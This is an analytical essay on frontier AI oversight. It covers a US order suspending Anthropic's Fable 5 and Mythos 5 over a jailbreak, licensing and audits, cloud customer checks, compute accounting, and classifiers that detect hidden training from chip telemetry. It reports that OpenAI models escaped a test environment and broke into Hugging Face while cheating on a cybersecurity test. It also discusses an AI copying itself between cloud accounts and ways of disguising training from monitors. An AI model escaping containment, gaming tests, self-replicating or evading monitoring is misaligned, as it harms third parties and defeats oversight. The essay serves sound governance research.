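Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time. Because it could not tell which users were American, it disabled both models for everyone, and they were offline by 10 pm.

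#### How serious was the jailbreak?

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. As the company understood it, the jailbreak consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known.

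*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, described a flaw in an Anthropic model as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". Sacks said Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or pull the model.

Anthropic later tested older and weaker models on the same material. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one of the flaws, and every model Anthropic tried could do this, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result, but others can easily check the claim, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company's position. If Anthropic is right, the order did little to keep this particular ability from foreign intelligence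 services, which could have used Kimi.

The government has published no technical evidence on the other side. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks", according to S&P Global (2026). When asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that tests frontier models. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the company changed them, and agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

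#### How access came back

On 26 June, Lutnick partly relaxed the order in a letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff, or to a list of named organisations and their foreign employees. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time, and the restrictions on Fable 5 remained.

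He withdrew the controls completely on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. It stopped the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless coding requests. According to Spencer Fane, the terms required Anthropic to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for releasing current and future models. Commerce could bring the controls back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

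Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, quickly share information about serious jailbreaks, and set aside computing power for government testing. These promises look more useful for long-term oversight than the new classifier. They resemble the conditions of a licence, except that they apply to only one company and nobody outside the government can tell what would count as a breach.

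### The government's two legal grounds

Lutnick relied on two provisions of export law, which the law firm Mayer Brown analyses in an article on Mondaq (2026).

Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used this power before. The same section provides for public notice and consultation between agencies. Four members of the US House of Representatives, from both parties, asked in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"* (2026) whether Commerce had gone through that process and, if not, what entitled it to skip the process. Kessler later told Congress that there had been no interagency review and that none was required.

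The other provision is section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations. It lets BIS notify a particular company, in an "is informed" letter, that it needs a licence because there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The letter takes effect without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that Commerce sends these letters fairly regularly to chip companies, usually about specific buyers in China. The June letter instead covered every foreign national, including, for example, a Canadian engineer at Anthropic's own office. Mayer Brown accept that the models' reported hacking abilities give some factual support to the concern about military intelligence, but find no precedent for a worldwide requirement on this basis.

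A more basic difficulty is that using a model may not be an export at all. Export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. But a user of Fable 5 sends it a question and gets an answer, while the weights stay on the server. Besides the 2009 opinion on cloud computing, Mayer Brown point to BIS advisory opinions from 2011 and 2014 that treated remote use of software as outside the rules.

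Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers how Commerce might respond by arguing that access to a model amounts to a release of its technology. Users can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, which involves asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The essay counters with an analogy to ordinary software. The regulations exclude object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, from the deemed-export rule, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously work back from it to the source code. The analogy seems right as a reading of the existing rules, but it is less persuasive as policy if distillation turns out to be much easier than reverse engineering.

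Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government and finds its authority plausible on its face. He thinks export law fits the model's weights best, but a control on weights alone would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees. A model's answers might also count as controlled technology if they contained information needed for a cyberattack. But to justify banning all foreign access on that theory, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not stop such answers, which was the point in dispute.

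Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, which left little practical reason for the case. Anthropic never challenged the order in court.

### What the order could reach

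The order worked quickly as incident response. Anthropic took less than five hours to take down two models used around the world, while Microsoft had needed seven weeks to act on the report about the Israeli military.

Anthropic could do this because it ran the service and was willing to obey; the government did not turn anything off itself. The same letter would not have stopped a thief who had copied the weights to servers abroad, or a model that was already copying itself. The episode also does not show what would have happened if Anthropic had refused and gone to court, where it might have had some chance of winning given the doubts about the law.

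The order also led to American users losing access, although it did not apply to them. Some of them were using Mythos 5 to find and fix flaws in their own systems. Better customer records would have made a narrower shutdown possible. Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect data on citizenship and nationality, according to a separate article on Mondaq (2026). Export law has thus pushed a model developer towards the kind of identity checks that researchers proposed for cloud providers.

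The letter did not stop Anthropic's American employees from running either model inside the company. This leaves a gap, because a model can do harm before it is released. In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, one of them an unreleased prototype, had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Spencer Fane, the models were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test, and Hugging Face began containing the intrusion before it knew OpenAI was responsible. A licence for release or foreign access would not have applied to that test. The regulator would have needed to license training and internal use, with rules about how developers contain their experiments.

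#### Voluntary review after June

The order also put pressure on other developers to comply with voluntary measures. On 26 June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the route in Executive Order 14409. Kahn (2026) argued in *Decision on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models* that the United States now had a licensing regime for frontier AI but did not want to admit it.

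Developers do face that pressure, but a licensing regime normally has rules that applicants can read. In August, five US senators (2026) asked the administration to explain its standards and legal authority, and to say what notice, deadlines and appeals a company could expect. They also asked how officials would distinguish an isolated jailbreak from a capability that creates an unacceptable risk. They warned that customers and allies would turn to Chinese models if American ones could become unavailable without notice. Some governments are already trying to reduce their dependence on American clouds.

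Anthropic does not object to a licensing power in principle. Its June statement supports letting the government block unsafe deployments under a transparent and fair statutory process. Congress also has bills before it on shutdown powers, including the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act.

### Can a licence supply its own evidence?

A well-drafted licensing law could avoid many of the faults of the June order. It could also require developers to keep logs, submit to audits and rehearse a shutdown, or lose the right to operate. Supporters can argue that this makes duties on cloud providers largely unnecessary, because a developer knows far more about its model than its cloud provider does, and the regulator should therefore get the information from the developer.

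Developers write the logs that auditors check, so the logs may not reveal a breach of the licence. If a licence permits one large training run and the company secretly carries out a second on chips it rents elsewhere, an auditor who reads the logs for the approved run will find nothing wrong. Only the chip owner's billing records would show the second run.

Government testing partly solves the problem, because CAISI can try a model itself instead of relying on the developer's account of how it behaves. But CAISI can test only the models that developers hand over, so it cannot discover a more capable model that a developer has kept back, or any model from a company that never applied for a licence.

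The auditor's independence matters too. On 29 September, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed a one-page accord on frontier AI. The companies promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor, and a board committee to oversee the results. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the accord is not legally binding and that no federal agency supervises it. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027.

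An auditor that the developer picks and pays has a reason to be lenient. A licensing law could instead let the regulator choose the auditor, or use research centres like those the Federation of American Scientists suggests. Even then, the auditor would mostly see the sites and systems that the developer declared.

Heim and colleagues propose that providers demand proof of approval before supplying compute for a very large run. This would give the regulator a way to find developers that had not applied, and the provider could stop the run if a developer ignored a suspension. It would not help with a developer like Google that trains mostly on its own machines, so the regulator would have to send inspectors there.

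## Customer checks and usage records kept by compute providers

A compute provider can demand proof of government approval only if it knows who its customer is and how much compute the customer has used. It can identify the customer through know-your-customer (KYC) checks and roughly calculate the compute used from its own bills. The US Commerce Department proposed KYC rules for American cloud companies in January 2024, but the proposal stalled.

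### A KYC scheme step by step

Suppose a young company registered in Ireland wants to rent 25,000 H100s from an American cloud provider for four months. Under the scheme that Egan and Heim designed, the provider would first check whether the order could take the customer over a threshold of total operations. They suggested initially setting the threshold at the amount used to train the leading models of 2023, such as GPT-4, so that the scheme would cover only a handful of customers. The provider would usually know about such an order well in advance, because an order this size involves negotiations with its sales team.

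The provider would then collect the company's proof of incorporation, registered address, tax number and list of directors. It would also identify the beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control the company. US financial rules count anyone who owns at least 25% of a company or has substantial control over it. The provider would record each owner's name, aliases, date of birth, nationality, home address and identity number, and check the information against official registers.

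The 25% ownership threshold leaves a gap. If five investors each held 20% of a company, none would reach it, and the provider would have to notice for itself if one of them was running the company.

Next, the company would explain in general terms what it wanted the chips for and name anyone it planned to sublet them to. The provider would check for warning signs listed by the government, such as a sanctioned owner, strong ties to a country of concern, money from an unclear source, or a request for far more compute than the leading models need. It would report any it found to the Commerce Department.

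The checks would continue during the rental. The provider would watch for customers who used more compute than the project they had described would need, or who seemed to be training a model after saying they would only run one. Identifying the type of workload is difficult, however. The provider would also record every decision to grant or refuse compute above the threshold.

Egan and Heim want a new unit in the Commerce Department to run the scheme. It could carry out spot checks, reward whistleblowers, fine providers, and order a provider to pause or stop serving a customer that broke the rules. They worry that providers would understand the technology much better than the officials supervising them. Even a fairly weak unit would have a list of who was renting enough compute to train a frontier model.

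### The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal

The US government first sought customer checks by cloud companies because foreign hackers rent American servers, attack from them, and move on before investigators can identify them. In January 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which told the Commerce Department to make cloud companies verify their foreign customers. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 later added reports on AI training, and the Department of Commerce's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) proposed one rule covering both.

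The identity checks would have covered every foreign customer, whether it wanted 25,000 chips or a free trial of one server. Before opening the Irish company's account, the provider would have had to collect its name, address, payment details, email address and phone number, and identify its beneficial owners, again using the 25% threshold. It would also have had to log the IP addresses the customer used to manage the account, with the date and time of each access. The department left out national identity numbers because it thought verifying them would be too burdensome. Providers could have chosen their own methods as long as they formed a "reasonable belief" about who the customer was.

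Once a provider had established that a customer and all its beneficial owners were US persons, the rest of the rule would not have applied to that account. A Delaware company with an owner in Shanghai would still have faced the checks, but only if the provider learned of that owner.

Customers can easily avoid such checks by going through resellers, who buy cloud capacity and rent it to others. The proposal would have made American providers responsible for ensuring that their foreign resellers ran the same checks on their own customers. A provider that knew a reseller had not fixed its failings would have had to end the relationship within 30 days.

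Providers would have kept identity records for at least two years after a customer closed or last used an account. This duty did not extend to records of how much compute the customer used. The closest the proposal came to a usage record was its report on AI training. A provider would have had 15 days to tell the department about a transaction that could let a foreign customer train a large model capable of assisting cyberattacks. The report would have included:

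- the customer's identity and its ultimate owners
- the estimated number of operations, and the expected start and finish dates
- the type of chip
- how the customer protected the model's weights, and any breaches in the previous four years.

The department left the exact definition of a large model to later rules, but it defined transactions broadly. For example, an American cloud company that invested in a foreign start-up and paid partly in cloud credits would have had to report the deal if it had reason to believe the start-up would use the credits to train a large model.

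For a four-month training run, a report within 15 days would have arrived early enough to be useful, but it is less clear what the department could have done with it. The customer did not need approval, and the department could restrict foreign accounts only after finding that they were linked to malicious cyber activity. Even then, providers would have had at least 180 days to comply, and the Irish company could have finished its model by then.

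The department would have had stronger powers over the providers themselves. Providers would have had to certify their procedures every year and report how often they had failed to verify a customer. The department could also have requested audits and sought civil or criminal penalties.

The department estimated that the rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 companies and cost them between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year in total. The range is wide mainly because the upper figures include every telecommunications reseller in the country. The department also assumed that each company would open between 100 and 1,000 relevant accounts a year. Even 1,000 looks very low for the four large providers that dominate the market, given that the rule covered free trials.

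AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI policies, still listed the rule as a proposal in March 2025. By then Trump had revoked Biden's order, which was the basis for the AI training reports. The identity checks still have a legal basis, because a presidential notice published in the Federal Register in March 2026 extended the emergency over malicious cyber activity for another year and named Executive Order 13984 as one of the steps taken in response. The Commerce Department could revive the identity checks, but it would probably need a new order for the training reports. The November 2026 export rule has imposed ownership checks on foreign data centres, so US requirements now seem stricter for a data centre in Malaysia than for one in Virginia.

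### Counting how much compute a customer has used

Providers bill for chips by the hour, so they already have most of what they need to estimate a customer's total:

compute used = number of chips × peak rate × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak rate that a job achieves in practice. Take a chip with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, roughly that of an H100, and utilisation of 40%, a little above the 34% that Heim and colleagues assume. In an hour, it performs 10^15 × 0.4 × 3,600, or 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP. A 10^26 FLOP training run therefore takes about 69 million chip-hours, which is 116 days on 25,000 chips. The time varies enormously with the number of chips:

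| Chips | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 760 | 38 days | 1 year | 10.4 years |
| 5,000 | 6 days | 58 days | 1.6 years |
| 25,000 | 28 hours | 12 days | 116 days |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

The provider knows the number of chips and hours exactly and can look up the peak rate. Utilisation is harder to estimate, because only some providers measure how heavily each chip is used. A provider that assumes 40% utilisation when the true figure is 50% will underestimate the total by a fifth. The total also depends on the number format, because an H100 can perform about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers. A customer who trains with 8-bit arithmetic could therefore reach 10^26 operations in around half the chip-hours.

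A bill is most useful for verification as an upper limit on how much computation a customer could have performed. A customer that rented 10 million chip-hours cannot have performed more than 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP at the peak rate, or about twice that in 8-bit arithmetic. Both figures are below 10^26 FLOP, so the bill is enough to verify a customer's claim that it did not carry out a run of that size on those machines.

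A customer can run up a large compute bill without doing a large training run. Egan and Heim note that developing a model can take two to four times as much compute as the final training run, because developers also run experiments. Serving a popular model also uses a lot of compute. A company that keeps 10,000 chips busy for a year uses 88 million chip-hours, enough for a 10^26 FLOP training run, but it may not have trained anything.

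#### Totals and capacity

A law can base its threshold on the total compute used in training, like the 10^26 FLOP in Biden's order, or on the capacity a customer can use at once, like the 12 million TPP (about 760 H100s) in the November 2026 export rule. A provider knows the capacity as soon as it signs the contract. But a threshold as low as 760 H100s would subject many ordinary businesses to frontier oversight even though they could not train a frontier model.

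A running total of a customer's compute use is a better guide to what the customer could have trained, but it builds up gradually. Egan and Heim suggest that providers set warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold. If the threshold is 10^26 FLOP, a customer using 25,000 chips would reach it about three weeks after the second warning, and one using 100,000 chips would reach it in six days. That leaves little time to identify a company's owners, so the checks should begin when the customer places a large order. The running total should determine which training runs the provider must report.

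### Splitting a training run between providers

US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, and some customers avoid this by making several smaller deposits, a practice known as structuring. A developer could similarly split a 10^26 FLOP training run across four providers, completing a quarter of it at each and then copying the partly trained weights to the next. Each provider would see 25,000 chips working for 29 days and a total of 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, too little to set off even the 50% warning.

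The developer could also rent 6,250 chips from each of the four providers at the same time and have the sites exchange updates for 116 days. Each provider would again count 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

If a customer split a training run across several providers, no provider could add up the pieces from its own records. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) proposes that providers pool their records. It assumes that fewer than ten cloud companies can host frontier training. Each company would report its large jobs to the others or to a central body, and could replace customers' names with identifiers.

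The provider would first check every job against three thresholds, one each for total operations, operations per second, and bandwidth between machines. A job that exceeded any of them would count as potential training. Seferis and Fist suggest setting the threshold for total operations at 10^24 FLOP if the law requires reports at 10^26, so that providers also notice the pieces of a larger run.

The central body would then add up the compute used by each customer's flagged jobs, combining jobs that ran one after another and jobs that ran at the same time while exchanging a lot of data. If the total reached the legal threshold, or the combined speed was high enough to train a frontier model within about three years, inspectors would examine the jobs more closely. In the example above, each quarter of the run is 25 times the reporting level, so the central body would receive four reports that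 add up to 10^26 FLOP.

Splitting the work into smaller pieces would not help the developer much, because it would take more than 100 pieces to keep each below 10^24 FLOP. The speed test might still detect the developer, since a three-year limit corresponds to only about 2,600 H100s on the figures used here. But many companies rent thousands of chips to serve finished models, and they would also trigger the test. Seferis and Fist would rather inspect some harmless customers than miss a dangerous training run.

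The method for pooling records relies on assumptions about what providers can measure and was not tested on real provider records. It also depends heavily on every job by the same customer carrying the same identifier, which requires reliable ownership checks. If a developer rents through four shell companies with different owners on paper, the central body will see four smaller customers. The hardest case is probably a training run that passes from one shell company to the next, because the weights move only three times and little else connects the accounts except the money that pays for them.

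The method also needs providers to recognise training. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) warns that this defence fails if customers can disguise training as other work.

Training at several sites at once is also becoming easier. Chips normally exchange updates after every training step, but *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes INTELLECT-1, a model trained over the internet with only one exchange every 38 minutes. Seferis and Fist argue that even a thousandfold cut in communication would leave a noticeable, regular pattern because frontier models are so large. For example, a model with a trillion parameters takes up 2 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, so sending an uncompressed copy every 38 minutes would amount to about 76 terabytes a day from each site.

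This is a lot of data, but a developer could compress it or vary the timing. Seferis and Fist acknowledge that their method would fail if the sites hardly needed to communicate, for example because each trained a separate part of the model and the developer joined the parts at the end.

#### Sharing records between competitors

Antitrust law may restrict what competing cloud companies can tell one another about their customers. Egan and Heim recommend that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission publish guidance, and note that both agencies already consider well-designed sharing of cyber-threat information unlikely to cause antitrust problems. Providers could also use private set intersection, a cryptographic technique that lets two companies identify their shared customers without revealing the rest of their lists. Reporting to a government body would avoid direct exchanges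 between competitors, but would give the government a lot of commercially sensitive information.

Under the 2024 proposal, a provider could apply for an exemption from the identity checks, and joining a data-sharing consortium would count in its favour. This was an odd way to encourage sharing, because shared records are much less useful for detecting a split training run if the providers have not verified who their customers are.

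A law could also ban splitting a training run to avoid reporting, just as it is a crime to split cash transactions for the same purpose. The ban might deter large developers better than any detection method, because many employees would know what the company was doing and any of them could report it.

### How far the comparison with banking holds

When it announced the 2024 proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security pointed out that other industries already have KYC requirements. Banking has the longest experience with them. According to Egan and Heim, regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting requirements between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. In 1985, a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reporting and to more attempts by customers to evade it. Some cloud companies may be more willing to comply than banks were, since Microsoft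 has called for KYC rules, but compliance would probably still be low without penalties.

The system is also expensive, and banks pay for most of it. The White House's 2024 budget included $229 million for FinCEN, the Treasury agency that enforces the rules, with funding for 350 staff. LexisNexis Risk Solutions estimated that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on complying with financial crime rules in 2022, nearly 180 times the FinCEN figure. LexisNexis sells compliance services, so its estimate may be too high. Neither figure measures how much crime the checks prevent, which a government would most want to know before copying them.

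KYC for compute should cost far less than it does for banks. Even the Commerce Department's highest estimate for its rule, which covered foreign customers of every size, was under half of 1% of what banks spend. A scheme limited to frontier training would involve only a few providers and customers. A money launderer can split a large sum into deposits at many banks that look like ordinary shop income, but few companies can supply the 69 million chip-hours a frontier developer needs, which would cost $69 million even at a dollar an hour. Egan and Heim expect most customers to fall either far below the threshold or well above it. Officials could probably read every report themselves, which no financial regulator can do.

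Suspicious behaviour is harder to define for compute than for banking. A bank may become suspicious if a restaurant with no diners deposits large amounts of cash every week, but a developer training a dangerous model rents the same chips, in the same quantities, as one training a safe model. Officials can use KYC to identify whom to question, but they will usually have to learn about the model from the developer or by testing it.

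Providers also have more to lose than banks do by reporting a customer. A large bank loses little income when it closes a launderer's account, but a cloud company might lose the tenant of an entire data centre, or damage a business it partly owns, as Amazon would if it reported Anthropic. A regulator should therefore be wary of leaving too much to the provider's judgement. A duty to report every training run above a fixed size gives the provider less room to avoid reporting than a duty to report whatever seems suspicious.

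A fixed compute threshold would soon go out of date. Seferis and Fist cite estimates that algorithms improve about threefold each year, so a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today might take about 10^25 in two years. Officials would have to keep lowering the threshold to cover equally capable models, and more customers would need checks. Inflation has the opposite effect on a fixed cash threshold, which covers more transactions every year.

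Banks also have international support that cloud companies lack. The Financial Action Task Force sets common standards and publishes lists of countries that fail to meet them, and 166 national financial intelligence units share information through the Egmont Group. Egan and Heim would like to see a similar organisation for compute. Without one, a customer that an American provider turns away could try a provider abroad.

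### Tracing an incident back to a customer

Provider records may matter most after something has gone wrong. Suppose a hospital discovers that someone broke into its network from a rented server. The hospital's logs record the attacker's internet address and the time of the attack. The provider that owns the address can look up which account was using it, who opened the account, how they paid, and which other addresses they managed it from. Investigators can then trace the payment to a bank and the addresses to other accounts, perhaps including some the attacker has not used yet. If the same customer had rented a large cluster, investigators would have reason to ask whether the customer had used it to train a model to carry out the attack.

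The Department of Commerce wanted compute providers to keep records because attackers quickly switch to new servers and destroy the evidence on the old ones. Keeping records for two years should be enough for most hacking cases, but it may be too short for AI, since a developer could train a model, close its account, and lose control of the model three years later.

Hugging Face had difficulty identifying who was responsible when OpenAI's models broke into its systems. A compute provider might have helped if the attack came from machines it rented to OpenAI. The 2024 proposal would not have required the provider to keep records for this purpose, because OpenAI is an American company, but the provider would almost certainly know who OpenAI is without a KYC scheme.

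Identity checks would be more useful against an AI system copying itself between cloud accounts. Such a system would probably use many small accounts, far below any threshold meant for frontier training, so the thorough checks that Egan and Heim propose would miss them. The Commerce proposal would have covered small accounts, but only foreign ones. Egan and Heim suggest combining the two approaches, with light checks on all customers and thorough ones above the threshold.

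Light checks could also make it harder for the system to open accounts, because it would have to pass as a real person or company. If it took over existing accounts instead, the records would lead investigators to its victims.

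## Telling from outside what a computer is being used for

A provider's bills show how much compute a customer bought, but not whether the customer used it to train a frontier model or to run a finished one for the public. To find out without reading the customer's code, the provider would have to rely on physical signs such as how much power the chips draw. Engineers call this workload classification, and Seferis and Fist's method for catching split training runs depends on it.

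### The traces that training leaves

During inference, a chip passes data forwards through the model to produce an answer. Training starts with the same forward pass, then the chip works backwards through the model to calculate how much each internal number contributed to the error. It adjusts those numbers, in a step called the optimizer update, and moves on to the next batch of data.

The backward pass takes about twice as much calculation as the forward pass, so training on a page of text uses roughly three times as much energy as running the finished model on it. During the optimizer update, the chip mostly moves numbers in and out of memory, and its power draw briefly dips.

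Training also makes a large cluster's power use rise and fall in a regular cycle. Chips that are training one model calculate at the same time, then stop to share their results before any of them can continue. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) puts this cycle at about one second, with power falling by around 30% while the chips communicate. Inference usually has no such cycle, because users' requests arrive at different times.

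Some inference looks like training, though. Reading a long prompt keeps a chip's calculating units busy, much as training does, whereas memory speed limits how fast the chip can write the reply. A provider that relied only on the ratio of calculation to memory traffic would make many mistakes. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari tested 286 deliberately difficult examples of inference on an H100, and 101 of them fell within the range typical of training. A classifier therefore needs to look at how the readings change over time.

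### From readings to a verdict

Rahman and Tajdari tested their classifier on nine models of Nvidia chip, from a laptop processor to the B200. They used nine readings that the chips already supply: power draw, temperature, memory in use, how busy the chip and its memory are, two clock speeds, and the data flowing in and out. They took each reading once a second, which did not measurably slow the chips. They made 1,404 runs of 162 workloads, of which 867 were training, 352 were inference, and 185 were other jobs such as physics simulations, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining.

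The next step is to turn the readings into features, which are numbers that summarise a stretch of the job. Rahman and Tajdari cut each run into windows, usually 30 seconds long, and calculated 166 features for each window. Most are simple statistics, such as the average power draw or the highest temperature. Others describe patterns, such as whether power rises and falls at regular intervals, or how soon memory use levels off after the job starts.

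The classifier is a random forest made up of 400 decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the features and ends with a classification. A program chooses the tests that best separate examples whose correct classifications are already known. Combining the trees' classifications gives an estimated probability that the chip is training a model.

For practical use, Rahman and Tajdari recommend first asking whether the job is AI, then whether it is training or inference. For the second question, they leave out absolute levels of power and memory use so that the answer depends on the pattern of the work, not on the size of the chip or model.

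The classifier correctly labeled 98.2% of the windows from runs it had not learned from. It flagged 98.9% of the training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others. Five-second windows worked almost as well. A classifier that had learned from eight of the chip models was more than 99% accurate on the ninth, as long as nobody was trying to hide what the chips were doing.

#### A probe on the power cable

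In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and sampled the current 10 million times a second. Their 930 ordinary recordings, each five seconds long, cover 17 open-weight language models and 25 non-AI workloads.

The classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on language models it had not seen. Always guessing "training" would have been right 55% of the time. The optimizer update was the clearest sign of training. A cheaper instrument would probably work, because accuracy was still about 95% with only 38,000 samples a second.

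All the inference in these recordings processed input text without generating any. This kind of inference is arguably harder to distinguish from training than text generation is, but testing only this kind leaves out much of the computation involved in running a chatbot.

Some evidence also suggests that these classifiers do badly when conditions change. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used new recordings from the same model of chip to test two classifiers that Gargiulo and Kulp had published. One labelled every window of prompt reading as training. The other made that mistake only 2.4% of the time but completely missed one run of hidden training. The new recordings came from a different measuring set-up, so this wasn't a fair test of the original result, but a provider's equipment and customers would also be different.

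Both teams detected deliberately disguised training less reliably. For the hardest disguises absent from a classifier's training data, detection rates were 43–87% in Rahman and Tajdari's experiments and 48–88% in Gargiulo and Kulp's, although an extra rule raised the latter to at least 98%. On the four models where Gargiulo and Kulp measured the effect on speed, their disguises slowed training by 28–69%.

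### Why most alarms could be false

An accurate classifier can still produce mostly false alarms if training is rare. Suppose a provider runs 10,000 jobs in a month, of which 100 are training runs, and judges each job once with Rahman and Tajdari's error rates:

| | Flagged as training | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Other jobs | 303 | 9,597 | 9,900 |
| Total | 402 | 9,598 | 10,000 |

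The classifier labels about 97% of the jobs correctly and misses only one training run, yet three out of four of its flags are wrong. In the experiment, 97% of flags were correct because more than half of the runs were training. That share would be much lower for a provider whose customers mostly do other things.

Real jobs also last much longer than 30 seconds. A week of inference contains 20,160 windows, and at the same error rate about 600 of them would look like training. If the provider flagged a job after one suspicious window, it would flag nearly every long job it hosted. It could instead wait until most of a job's windows looked like training. This would get rid of random errors, but it would not help with an inference job whose normal pattern happens to resemble training, since that job would look like training all week.

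A size threshold helps much more, because most of the 10,000 jobs would be far too small to matter for frontier AI. Suppose only 50 of them use more than 10,000 chips, and 20 of those are training runs. With the same error rates, the provider would flag about 20 training runs and one other job, so roughly one flag in 21 would be wrong.

With only 50 large jobs, the provider's staff could ask every customer what it was doing and use the classifier to check the answers. If a customer said it was running a chatbot but the readings looked like training for three days, staff could call to ask why. The explanation might be innocent, such as a large batch of documents that the customer wanted a model to read.

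The consequences of a flag therefore matter as much as the error rate. A provider could tolerate 303 false alarms a month if each led to a phone call, but not if each automatically cut off a customer, which might be a hospital. The provider can also set how confident the classifier must be before it raises a flag. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator searching for secret training to accept more false alarms than a cloud company that wants to keep its customers happy.

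### From eight chips to tens of thousands

Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight chips at a time, all in one machine, and Gargiulo and Kulp used one. A frontier training run uses tens of thousands of chips. Larger jobs may well be easier to recognise, because the chips have to keep exchanging data. On machines with several chips, Rahman and Tajdari detected at least 99.6% of disguised training, even when the classifier had not been trained on that disguise. But machines in a large cluster communicate over different networks from the chips inside one machine, and Rahman and Tajdari did not test those networks.

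Both teams also used only Nvidia chips, although Google and Amazon run a lot of AI on chips they designed themselves. Neither team included reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many answers and learns from the ones that score well. Much of that work is inference, so a classifier that learned from simpler kinds of training might not recognise it as training.

The best evidence about whole data centres comes from a simulation. Kimpson and colleagues modelled a site's power draw and looked for the roughly once-a-second rhythm of training at the main supply. A meter taking at least two readings a second could detect at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a 1% false-alarm rate.

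A day has 288 five-minute periods, so a false-alarm rate of 1% per period would still mean about three false alarms a day at every site. Kimpson and colleagues therefore added up the evidence from successive periods and raised an alarm only when the total became very unlikely for a site doing inference. That cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.1% per day. They still caught 87% of training runs within a day when the runs used the most effective disguise they tried, and in a small experiment that disguise nearly doubled the compute needed for training.

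These figures are promising, but they depend on how closely the simulation resembles a real site. Kimpson and colleagues based the training part of their model on published measurements but had to design the inference part themselves. They also warn that the meter detects a regular rhythm, not training itself. Processing documents in large batches and running some non-AI programs can produce a similar rhythm.

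Measurements from real data centers would settle much of this, but the companies that run them keep the data private. A government could require large providers to test classifiers on their own records and report the error rates before any law relied on the results. This would cost providers fairly little. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates workload classification as deployable now where customers cooperate, but not yet where they try to evade it.

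### Who controls the readings

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier works only if the readings are genuine. This is usually a reasonable assumption on rented machines, because the provider controls the hardware and the software that collects the readings. A customer can change how its job behaves but cannot easily falsify the readings. A provider such as Amazon could therefore give a regulator useful evidence about a customer's job.

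When a company uses its own machines, however, its own software collects the readings. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that the company could then invent readings or send old ones from a permitted job. A better classifier would not help, because the data it received would still be false.

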